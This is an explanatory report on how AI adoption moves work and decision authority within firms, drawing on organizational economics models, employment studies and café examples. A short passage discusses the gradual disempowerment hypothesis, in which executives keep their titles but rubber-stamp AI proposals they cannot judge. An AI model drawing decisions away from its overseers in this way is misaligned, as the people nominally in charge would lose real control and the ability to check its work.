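# Who gets automated and who keeps decision authority as AI spreads through firms

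## How firms divide work, decisions and ownership

When a company adopts artificial intelligence (AI), software takes over work that employees used to do. Authority over prices, staffing and purchases often moves too, and perhaps eventually authority over the company's direction. Labor economists have mostly studied the changes in work. Economists of organizations have long studied decision authority, as have scholars of corporate governance, the rules by which owners, directors and managers run a company. Findings about jobs do not settle questions about control, because a firm can cut staff while its chief executive gains more control over what remains, or keep every employee and hand their decisions to a machine.

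### Three questions about a café chain

In September 2025, Starbucks announced an app that would count the milk, syrups and other drink supplies in its stores. The company dropped the app nine months after introducing it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, reported complaints that the app often miscounted items or missed bottles on the shelf. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, said that when the app counted too much of a product, the store received too little of it.

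A case like this raises three questions. The first is whose tasks the software took over, which here was the counting that store staff had done. The second is who held the decision right, meaning the recognized power to settle a given question, such as a price, a hire or an acquisition. By Addison's account, shipments followed the app's count whether or not it was right. The third is who could check the decider. Baristas could complain, but only headquarters could withdraw the app. It did so, calling this an operational decision to move to a single way of counting. An outside business partner can also go to court. A large Pizza Hut franchisee, which runs restaurants under contract with the chain, sued over an AI delivery system that it blamed for late orders.

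A person can lose tasks and keep authority, or the reverse. In 2025, according to Restaurant Business' *Starbucks is handing the keys for its improvements to store managers*, Starbucks deliberately avoided using an algorithm to staff its stores and left the decision to store managers and their district managers. Suppose it now adds software that drafts the weekly roster. If the store manager can change the draft, she saves an evening's work and still decides who works when. If headquarters locks the roster but she still has to find cover when somebody is ill, she keeps much of the work but loses the decision. Starbucks plans to use AI for data-driven scheduling, and the same software could have either effect. The company's Smart Queue tool already puts drink orders in sequence, while baristas still make the drinks.

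The startup Andon Labs has taken this split much further at a café in Stockholm. In *The barista is human*, Brooks (2026) described how people there brew and serve the coffee while an AI agent, a program that acts on its own to pursue a goal, does most of a manager's job. The agent, nicknamed Mona, advertised for staff, secured the food permits and orders the stock. One barista told Brooks that the workers were safe and that "the middle bosses" should worry. The café is weak evidence that this arrangement is profitable. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the tiny shop and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Nearly seven months after the café opened, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

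### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists the terms "formal authority" and "real authority". Formal authority is the right to decide that a contract, a law or an organization chart gives someone. Real authority is effective control over what the firm decides, and it often lies with whoever holds the information. A chief executive who signs whatever an expert proposes or a forecasting system outputs has formal authority but no real authority. She could refuse at any time but does not, because she knows too little to choose better.

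Their model has a boss and a subordinate who face several projects that look alike at the start. The boss's favorite project would bring her a profit B. The subordinate may prefer a different one, because it is less work or looks good on his record, and his favorite brings her an expected profit of only αB. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice serves her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E and he does so with probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in effort. If she knows, she picks her own favorite. If only he knows, she approves his recommendation. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

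E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate decides in practice but has no formal right to. Suppose a busy chief executive knows the answer to 10% of questions (E = 0.1) and an expert knows the answer to 90% (e = 0.9). Out of 100 questions, she settles 10 on her own knowledge, approves the expert's proposals on 81, and drops the 9 that neither can answer. Now suppose she gives the expert the formal right to decide. If both put in the same effort as before, the outcome can change only on the 9 questions where both know the answer.

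In this model, it makes sense for a boss to sign proposals unread only if she can count on the subordinate's preferred option to do her some good and choosing blindly herself could be ruinous. If his preferred option might do serious harm, she should demand evidence that it won't before she signs. If nobody in the firm can assess an AI system's proposals, she cannot tell whether these conditions hold.

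Bosses also have a reason to hold back on purpose, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has little to gain from investigating. Close supervision therefore reduces initiative. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to give up the formal right to decide matters that are minor to them but important to the subordinate, or where they trust the subordinate. This half of the theory is about motivating people, and software doesn't need motivating. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reworks the model for a choice between a person and AI.

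Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates as one method, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A boss who never overrules anyone may therefore have no control, or may have so much that subordinates propose only what the boss will accept.

At a shop that Andon Labs runs in San Francisco, who has authority varies from one decision to the next. The shop's AI, Luna, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, with $100,000 of the lab's money and an instruction to make a profit. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Two months later, Luna was reported to have dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people took part in that decision. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI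 store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy months before and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab is the legal employer of everyone in the shop, so it had formal authority over the dismissal. It also had a good share of the real authority, since it had asked Luna to reassess the employee.

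### Owners, directors, executives and staff

In a large company, there is a gap between right and control at every level. Shareholders receive what is left after the company has paid its costs. They are its capital owners, a term that also covers anyone who owns a firm or its assets outright. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional pattern, in which shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* says that a board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it. Shareholders vote on certain fundamental matters, such as changes to the charter. On other matters, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state defers to the business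 judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully.

Executives are the chief executive and the senior managers who run the firm, whether or not they own much of it. Below them, middle managers (at Starbucks, the regional and district managers) make decisions within limits set from above and pass information in both directions. Front-line staff have few decision rights, but they know things that headquarters doesn't, which gives them some real authority. When Starbucks asked five store managers to try out new ideas, its chief operating officer, Mike Grams, said they talked about things behind the bar that are "not stuff we can get from Seattle", where the company has its head office.

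Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argued that owners leave their money in other people's hands because this lets some people specialize in managing and others in bearing risk, and that the firm's contracts split each decision into steps. Executives initiate a decision, such as an acquisition, the board ratifies it, executives implement it, and the board monitors the results. Having different people at different steps protects the owners. That protection would be weak if one AI system drafted the proposal, wrote the board's briefing on it and later reported the results.

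Shareholders are poorly placed to step in. Marks (1999) concluded in *The Separation of Ownership and Control* that they have little or no direct control over management, and gave the usual explanation that scattered owners have trouble acting collectively. A shareholder who owns 0.1 percent of a company and spends $100,000 to stop a $20 million mistake gets back only $20,000, while the other shareholders receive the rest of the benefit without paying. As a result, according to Aghion and Tirole, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

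All this matters more because owners and executives want different things. Owners want profit, and those who hold shares in many companies can tolerate one of them failing. An executive has one job and cares about keeping it, about pay and reputation, and often about the size of what he or she runs. An owner would automate the chief executive's job if that raised profits, but the chief executive has good reason not to propose it. The conflict can also lead to too much AI, since a showy program may help an executive's career and earn the owners nothing. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School whom Rogelberg interviewed, observed that many retailers feel pressure to say they are doing something with AI before it can give real returns. His remark fits the theory, though he attributed the problem to hype and did not distinguish executives from owners.

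Companies try to reduce the conflict of interest between executives and owners by tying executives' pay to profits or the share price. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a bonus also raises the recipient's real authority, because the recipient looks harder for good projects and the owner, who now keeps less of the profit, has less reason to check. A founder who runs the firm but holds a third of the shares still has this conflict, which an owner-manager with all the shares avoids.

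### Layers and the span of control

Conflicting interests explain why firms need checks, but not why they have so many layers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) explains the layers using the knowledge hierarchy, a model the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Front-line workers try every problem first and pass the ones they cannot solve to a manager, who knows more but has to spend time on each question. A barista can deal with a blocked steam wand on an espresso machine, the shift supervisor may recognize an error code, and a fault that keeps coming back in forty stores ends up at headquarters. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." An assistant such as Starbucks' Green Dot Assist, which gives baristas recipes and helps them fix machines, can answer questions that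 would otherwise go to a manager.

In the knowledge hierarchy, the manager knows more than the worker, so the person with the right to decide is also the person able to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate often knows something the boss does not. Real companies contain both situations. A coffee chain's district manager may know better than any barista how to rescue a failing store, but not know, as the baristas do, why it has trouble on Tuesday mornings. The effect of AI on authority should therefore depend on whose knowledge the system replaces and who can see its output.

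The number of management layers depends on the span of control, which is the number of people, or AI agents, who report to one manager. A firm with 64 front-line workers and a span of 4 needs 16 managers, 4 more above them and 1 at the top, which makes 21 managers in three layers. With a span of 8, it needs only 8 managers and 1 above them, which makes 9 in two layers. The wider span removes 12 management jobs but no front-line jobs, and managers fall from about a quarter of the workforce to about an eighth. Removing layers of management in this way is called delayering. The span a manager can handle depends on how often people need help and how long each answer takes, and AI can change both.

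On the chart, the person at the top of the flatter firm is closer to the counter, with one layer of managers in between instead of two, but she does not necessarily control more. If she divides a 40-hour week equally among her direct reports, each gets ten hours with a span of 4 and five hours with a span of 8. Aghion and Tirole show that a wider span leaves a boss less informed about each subordinate's work, so she approves more proposals on trust and real authority shifts to her subordinates. They also find that the best-run firm keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded, because a boss with time to spare could not resist interfering.

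AI could relieve that overload by doing the monitoring for her. Executives and owners may then gain control, because they would need fewer managers and staff and so depend less on people who could refuse an order or who know better. Or even they may lose control to AI, if they keep their titles but sign off on proposals they can no longer judge. This second outcome is close to what the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts, which is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the institutions that depended on them.

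## Which layers of the firm AI replaces

Ide and Talamàs put the span of control into a formula that goes back to Garicano's knowledge hierarchy. A worker solves a share z of problems alone and takes the rest, 1 − z, to the manager. Each question uses up a share h of the manager's time, even if she turns out not to know the answer. If she serves n workers who have one problem each, their questions take h·n·(1 − z) of her time. A firm that fills her time exactly gives her

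n = 1/(h(1 − z)) workers.

Suppose each question takes a quarter of a manager's time (h = 0.25) and workers solve 75% of problems themselves (z = 0.75). She can then serve 16 workers, who together bring her four questions. If an AI assistant lets workers solve 90% of problems, she can serve 40, and a firm with 640 front-line workers would need 16 managers instead of 40. Raising z from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the span to 80. The same improvement in z removes a larger share of the remaining management jobs when workers already solve most problems themselves.

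AI could also widen the span to 40 by making each answer quicker. If workers still solve only 75% of problems but h falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the firm again needs 16 managers for its 640 workers. The two firms have the same organization chart, so counting managers would not show whom AI had helped, but the firms divide decisions differently. When AI helps the workers, managers settle 64 of every 640 problems. When AI helps the managers, they settle 160, as many as before, and each handles ten questions instead of four. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* similarly distinguishes tools that increase managers' capacity to supervise from tools that reduce their subordinates' need for supervision.

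### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

In the formula, AI changes z or h. Ide and Talamàs go further and let AI agents fill positions in the firm. In their model, people differ only in how much they know, and firms have at most two layers. The people who know least become workers, and those who know most become managers. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that human time is the bottleneck.

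Who gains depends on what the AI may do and how much it knows. An autonomous AI can work on problems by itself as well as give advice, while a non-autonomous one can only advise. In customer service, for example, the payments company Klarna automated more than 700 roles, whereas another large company gave its human agents an AI assistant that advised them in real time. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was a manager.

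Basic AI moves the most knowledgeable workers up the hierarchy into problem-solving. It supplies cheap routine labor, which lowers workers' pay and makes firms want more supervisors. The best managers switch to supervising AI agents, which are now the best workers available. The people who remain workers rely on less knowledgeable managers and produce less as a result. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where Beane and Anthony found that junior analysts were increasingly cut off from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve the juniors.

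Advanced AI supplies answers cheaply, so the least knowledgeable managers go back to routine work. The managers who keep their positions serve more workers than before, and the least knowledgeable workers now get help from AI. This case most resembles the popular picture of middle managers disappearing. The model has no middle layer as such, but the managers AI displaces are the ones closest to the workers in knowledge.

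In both cases, people who know exactly as much as the AI lose, because an agent can do everything they can. The most knowledgeable people gain whether the AI is basic or advanced, provided that it cannot solve every problem and that asking for help is easy enough. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

The model's wage formula shows what the gains at the top depend on. A manager who solves a share s of problems and supervises AI agents that solve a share a earns

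w = n(s − a), where n = 1/(h(1 − a)).

Each agent produces s with the manager's help, and the firm pays a to rent it because that is what the agent would produce alone. Take a manager who can solve 95% of problems, with h = 0.25 as before. If the agents solve 75%, she supervises 16 of them and earns 16 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 3.2 units of output. If the agents improve to 90%, she supervises 40 but earns only 40 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 2. Better AI thus gives her a larger team but lower pay. Somebody who could solve every problem would earn 4 in both cases. If the AI could solve everything, even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off than before AI.

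When AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people become the biggest winners, since AI answers their questions without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI, and may earn less than they did without any AI. Total output is also lower, because some computing power sits idle. If executives belong to the most knowledgeable group, they have a financial reason to prefer AI that does front-line work over AI that helps the people doing it.

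Nobody in this model becomes unemployed, because it assumes more production opportunities than people and agents can take up. Ide and Talamàs also consider the opposite case, in which computing power exceeds those opportunities. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it cannot solve. The model's managers also do not hire, dismiss or sign anything. A real manager could stop being useful as an adviser and still keep her decision rights, or the firm could keep her only because somebody has to approve what the AI proposes.

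### Errors and decisions that still need a person

Generative AI can make mistakes that only someone who knows the subject will notice. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add the work of checking AI output to the knowledge hierarchy. In their model, if AI carries out front-line tasks, firms hire fewer juniors but want them to know more, so that they can catch errors without asking an expert. Firms can hire juniors who know less if AI instead extends what front-line workers can do, stands in for the experts, or speeds up the experts' answers.

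In all four arrangements, the span of control narrows at first, then widens as AI improves. Suppose a firm has 40 workers and 4 experts, and AI takes over half of the front-line work. The hard questions still come in, so the firm keeps its 4 experts for 20 workers, and the span falls from 10 to 5. Once the remaining workers know enough to refer fewer cases, the firm can cut experts as well. A firm could become more top-heavy in the first years of adoption and flatter afterwards.

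There may also be a limit to how flat it can get. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, splits the time that each worker costs a manager into a routine part, which AI reduces, and a floor, which it does not. The floor stands for consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. The cost per worker is

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK),

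where c₀ is the cost before AI, f the floor, K the firm's stock of AI and γ the speed at which AI reduces the routine part. The manager's span is at most 1/c. However much AI the firm adds, that limit stays below 1/f.

With Farach's illustrative values (c₀ = 0.3, f = 0.06 and γ = 1), a manager can coordinate 3.3 workers without AI and 12.2 when K reaches 10, but always fewer than 17. Without a floor, the span would be 36.7 at K = 10 and would keep growing. For a firm with 1,000 workers, Farach's formula gives six layers without AI and three at K = 10, and further investment never reduces the number below three. Consequential decisions take up 20% of a manager's time without AI and 73% at K = 10, and the share approaches 100% as K grows further. If the floor exists, delayering leaves fewer managers, each making more of the consequential decisions.

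Farach says the floors are "imposed, not measured". The way they vary with a manager's skill is also imposed, and the numbers above come from one choice of values. The model has four scenarios, depending on whether AI's savings go to all managers or mainly to the most skilled, and on whether AI creates new tasks. Under its rules for teams and pay, a manager whose floor is half a colleague's ends up earning about 1.6 times as much. Pay inequality among managers can peak before settling at a lower level. In one example, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, reaches 0.279 and later falls towards 0.228. In the September 2026 version, Farach withdrew an earlier claim that inequality among managers always rises faster when AI favors the skilled more strongly. Researchers could test for a floor by recording whether managers still spend as long reviewing each subordinate's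 consequential decisions once AI handles the routine work.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the costs of AI and human skill and conclude that AI makes firms flatter. They assume that, after adjusting for the risk of failure, the price of AI capability rises no faster than the price of human skill. Under some conditions, this makes middle managers especially exposed to replacement. The result depends on the cost assumption, which they describe as a premise and do not test on data.

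### Junior staff

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, firms that invested in AI tended to shift towards junior staff. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used workers' résumés and job ads to measure US firms' AI investment and the make-up of their workforces. As firms invested, their share of junior workers rose significantly, and their workforces became more educated and more specialized in science, engineering and IT.

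Since 2023, junior employment has fallen at US firms that adopt generative AI, while senior employment has kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 281,111 US firms from 2015 to 2025 through LinkedIn résumés and job ads. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022, then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to the others after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and the trend did not change after ChatGPT's release.

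Adopters differ from other firms, so Hosseini and Lichtinger checked the result in several ways. They compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, and again found a fall of about 9%. When they lined firms up by the date of their first such job ad, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was down 8% after eight quarters. The fall was also concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, where junior employment at adopters shrank by roughly 7% relative to the least exposed occupations while senior employment kept rising.

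Payroll records show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. An earlier version of the paper found a relative decline of 16% after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, and affected employment more than pay.

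These results look odd beside experiments in which AI helps beginners most. In customer support, for instance, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and novices gained the most. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain the difference by splitting the change in demand for juniors into three parts:

change in junior jobs = − tasks that AI takes over ± the effect of faster work on the remaining tasks + tasks that move from seniors to juniors.

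Experiments hold tasks fixed, so they measure how much faster juniors become but not which tasks they lose. Faster work may itself reduce hiring, because a firm that needs a certain amount of each task needs fewer people to do it. Only moving tasks from seniors to juniors is sure to create junior jobs. To check whether tasks were moving this way, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. Tasks exposed to AI disappeared faster from junior ads at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior ads.

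Most of the fall in junior jobs at firms that adopted AI came from slower hiring. Fewer juniors left these firms than before, and slightly more were promoted. In Sweden, ProMarket reports, employers with high AI exposure also cut jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 almost entirely by hiring less, and the change in layoffs and resignations was about a quarter as large. Sweden's legal limits on dismissals may explain part of this, but American firms did much the same without such rules. Cutting jobs this way meets little resistance inside the firm because no current employee loses a job.

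Not every study finds an effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where AI adoption left earnings and hours unchanged, and US household survey data in which more and less exposed occupations showed no systematic difference. They also point out that the decline in junior jobs they found began in early 2023, surprisingly soon for automation to have caused it. Firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If those expectations were too high, some of the junior jobs could come back.

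### Middle managers and executives

The evidence on managers is older and less direct. Babina and colleagues found that the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell as firms invested in AI. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, found that firms flatten their hierarchies after adopting AI. They used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map the layers of more than 3,100 US public firms, which had ten on average. Firms with more layers had better operating performance but higher administrative costs, so flattening does not clearly benefit owners.

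Job ads suggest that firms that adopt AI want more managers. *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, by Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, measured adoption by the AI skills that US firms asked for in job ads between 2010 and 2022. Firms with more AI posted more managerial vacancies, both in number and as a share of all their vacancies. The link was strongest in manufacturing and in firms that spend heavily on research and development. According to IESE, the business school where several of the researchers work, each additional percentage point of AI adoption went with 2.5% to 7.5% more management vacancies. Startups Magazine reported that total vacancies fell by as much as 8% for the same increase.

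The firms in that study also asked managers less often for budgeting, planning and staff management, and more often for creativity, sales management and dealing with stakeholders. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of 1,820 listed US companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, found a similar decline in demand for routine management. Companies with more exposure to generative AI cut their demand for coordination skills by 21.3% and for skills in dividing up tasks by 23%. Demand for people who assign tasks to staff, design incentives or resolve conflicts did not change significantly. These results roughly fit Farach's split between routine coordination and a floor, although the study covers job ads and not how managers spend their time. *Skill Deprioritization* treats the declines as early signs of what firms expected from AI, rather than as proof that firms had reorganized.

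Executives appear least affected so far. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Berger and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT's release, ads for entry-level office jobs fell markedly while ads for executive positions rose. This fits a basic AI that works alone and makes the people above it more valuable. It doesn't show that AI cannot do executives' work, because executives have little reason to automate their own jobs.

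### Why the findings seem to conflict

Findings appear to conflict on whether AI has raised or lowered the number of junior staff, and whether it has removed managers or increased demand for them.

| Study | What it counts | Junior staff | Managers and senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Shares of the workforce, before ChatGPT | Larger share | Smaller share of middle managers and seniors |
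| Alekseeva and colleagues | Job ads, 2010–2022 | Not counted separately | More managerial vacancies |
| Ewens and Giroud | Layers in public firms | Not counted separately | Fewer layers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Employees, 2015–2025 | Down about 9% at adopters | No break in trend |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees on payrolls, to June 2026 | 19% gap for ages 22–25 in exposed jobs | No comparable gap for experienced workers |

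Differences in the kind of AI studied probably explain much of the disagreement about junior workers. The systems that firms bought before 2022 were good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and firms needed technically trained people to build and run them. Many of the extra junior workers that Babina and colleagues observed may have been such specialists, which would fit the rise in science degrees and IT skills. Generative AI can draft, code and summarize, so it does much of the work that firms used to give beginners. In Ide and Talamàs's terms, firms now use it more as a basic co-worker than as an adviser. But the studies of different kinds of AI also cover different periods, so they cannot separate the effects of generative AI from those of other changes after 2022.

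That explanation doesn't account for the disagreement about managers, because Babina and colleagues and Alekseeva and colleagues both studied the years before generative AI spread. One study counted employees and the other counted vacancies, and vacancies can rise while employment falls. For example, a firm with 100 managers might usually lose 10 a year and advertise 10 replacements. After adopting AI, it might lose 25 because it no longer wants people whose main skill is planning and budgeting, and advertise 15 posts for managers of a different kind. Its managerial vacancies would have risen by half, but it would have 10 fewer managers. The change in the skills that firms ask for makes this plausible, but neither study tracked whether firms replaced managers in this way.

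The categories used in these studies also make it hard to tell whether firms are removing layers of management. Hosseini and Lichtinger sort employees into seven levels and call everyone from associate upwards "senior", so this group mixes managers, directors and executives with experienced professionals who may manage nobody. If a firm dismissed 12 middle managers and hired 12 associates, its senior employment would not change, so the study's results are compatible with heavy delayering or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort by age, which is an even weaker guide to who manages whom. Ewens and Giroud would count a firm as flattening if it removed a layer by giving its managers front-line work or moving them all to the same level, even if it kept every manager.

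Measures of adoption differ as well. Alekseeva and colleagues looked for AI skills in job ads, while Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter only if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how exposed each occupation is to AI, not whether firms adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method misses firms whose employees use AI without an official project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Their adopters average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and juniors make up 41% of their staff, against 55% at other firms, so what happened at adopters may not happen at a typical employer. Workers whom adopters do not hire may also find jobs elsewhere.

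The model by Xu and colleagues suggests how the findings could fit together over time. If spans of control narrow first and widen later, firms in the early years of generative AI should employ fewer juniors and about as many experienced people. They should cut the layers above only once AI makes fewer errors or its users get better at catching them. Firms that had used older kinds of AI for a decade might already have reached the flatter stage. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet followed the same firms through both stages. The evidence for the fall in junior hiring since 2023 comes from two large and quite different data sources. None of these studies reports a separate headcount for middle managers at firms that use generative AI.

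### Delayering in 2025 and 2026

In a worldwide survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) lists Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies that were removing middle management, merging departments or using AI agents for routine work.

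The Korn Ferry figure of 41% is a share of employees, not companies, so a few very large employers could account for much of it. It also includes layers that companies cut for any reason, so it cannot confirm the research firm Gartner's forecast that a fifth of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure by 2026. Goldman herself described the flattening as "far from mainstream" in June 2026. The largest changes were at companies that already made advanced use of technology, whatever their industry, and many other organizations lacked the systems to automate coordination on a large scale.

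Companies also cut staff for reasons other than AI. Commentators have blamed the weak market for graduates on economic uncertainty, offshoring and over-hiring during the pandemic. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, since they rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, concluded that interest rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at firms that adopted AI responds differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy. This report cites no comparable test for management layers, where the main evidence on causes is what executives say about their own cuts. Executives have reason to mention AI, because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people.

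Layoffs at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, show how hard such statements are to interpret. The company cut roughly 20% of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He said the aim was to change the kind of work the company does, not to reduce headcount, and that it had a record number of open positions. Falling demand is unlikely to explain these cuts, but a decision to spend more on growth and less on administration could explain them, with or without AI.

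AI's abilities do not fully explain who stayed, either. Cloudflare kept its "builders", such as engineers, even though writing code is one of the things AI does best. Prince chose which work the company would keep paying people to do. Some of the jobs he cut were in internal auditing, which checks the company's records and controls, including those that executives rely on and answer for.

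## How AI moves decisions from local managers to headquarters

When a chain removes its district managers, it has to pass their decisions down to its stores or up to headquarters. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a famous argument for passing decisions down, though he was writing about whole economies, not firms.

Hayek was arguing against Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a planning board with enough information could set a country's prices and production targets. He replied that no board could ever get that information, because much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A carrier knows that a truck will come back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which spare stock would last through a missed delivery. People often cannot put such knowledge into words, and the truck has left by the time a report reaches the center. Hayek concluded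 that the person on the spot should decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of this argument still holds if AI can record what people on the spot know and a central office can use it all.

### The prediction of 1958

The debate over whether computers centralize decisions predates AI. In 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would return decisions to the top of large companies and reduce the number of middle managers. In *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, Zannetos and Sertel (1970) counted them among those who expected centralization, but noted that the literature by then held "a full spectrum of arguments".

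Middle managers did not disappear when people predicted they would. *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) reports that nearly all Fortune 1000 companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and that many people attributed this to information technology. Yet earlier research had linked the technology to more middle managers, and thirty years of studies had produced inconsistent findings. The findings may conflict partly because executives can use computers to do without middle managers, while middle managers can use them to take on more work and staff.

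The prediction that decisions would move to headquarters has held up better, at least in manufacturing. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* used US Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 plants to study software that makes forecasts from a firm's data. Use of this software rose markedly between 2010 and 2015. Plants where headquarters chose which data to gather had less freedom to make decisions and more employees who knew their numerical targets. This is a correlation, so it may also mean that companies that already preferred central control bought more forecasting software.

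### Why local knowledge protects local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build on the property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract covers every situation. In situations the contract doesn't cover, the owner of an asset decides what to do with it. Their simplest case has a headquarters and two local managers, who could each be running a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can enforce, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds.

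How headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds determines how hard each of them tries. The model uses the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over the six orders in which the three could join. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she can only produce alone. In one order, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two she joins last. Her reward for extra effort therefore gives a weight of 1/2 to what the effort yields when she works alone, 1/6 to what it yields with headquarters only, and 1/3 to what it yields with everybody.

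Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps because they can share a bakery. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is what a manager's extra effort yields if she runs her café alone, as a share of what it yields if she runs that café with headquarters. Count the latter as one unit, and let G be what her effort yields when all three work together. If headquarters owns both cafés, her reward for extra effort is

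G/3 + λ/6.

If she owns her café, it is

G/3 + 1/6 + α/2.

The last term is her fallback, since an owner can walk away with the ovens. Headquarters has more reason to put in effort when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so directing the cafés together has to make extra effort more than 60% more valuable.

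Hayek's argument applies when each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can run only one manager's café if she is the only one who cooperates. Under central ownership, a manager's reward then falls to G/3 + 1/6, which is less than she would get as an owner if she can achieve anything alone. Headquarters has the same incentive under either form of ownership, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

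### What happens when the knowledge can move

Codification removes this protection by turning what a person knows from experience into data or model weights that others can use. AI can digitize paper records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person knew, such as signs of fraud. Once headquarters can hold the local knowledge, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again. For two cafés with λ = 2 and α = 0.2, local ownership is better as long as only the managers know their neighborhoods. When headquarters has that knowledge in a database, central ownership is better even if the managers are as good at their jobs as before, because λ is above the threshold of 1.6.

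A headquarters that has the knowledge may still be unable to digest it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this second obstacle by giving the firm N local units, of which headquarters can process only K in time to coordinate them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

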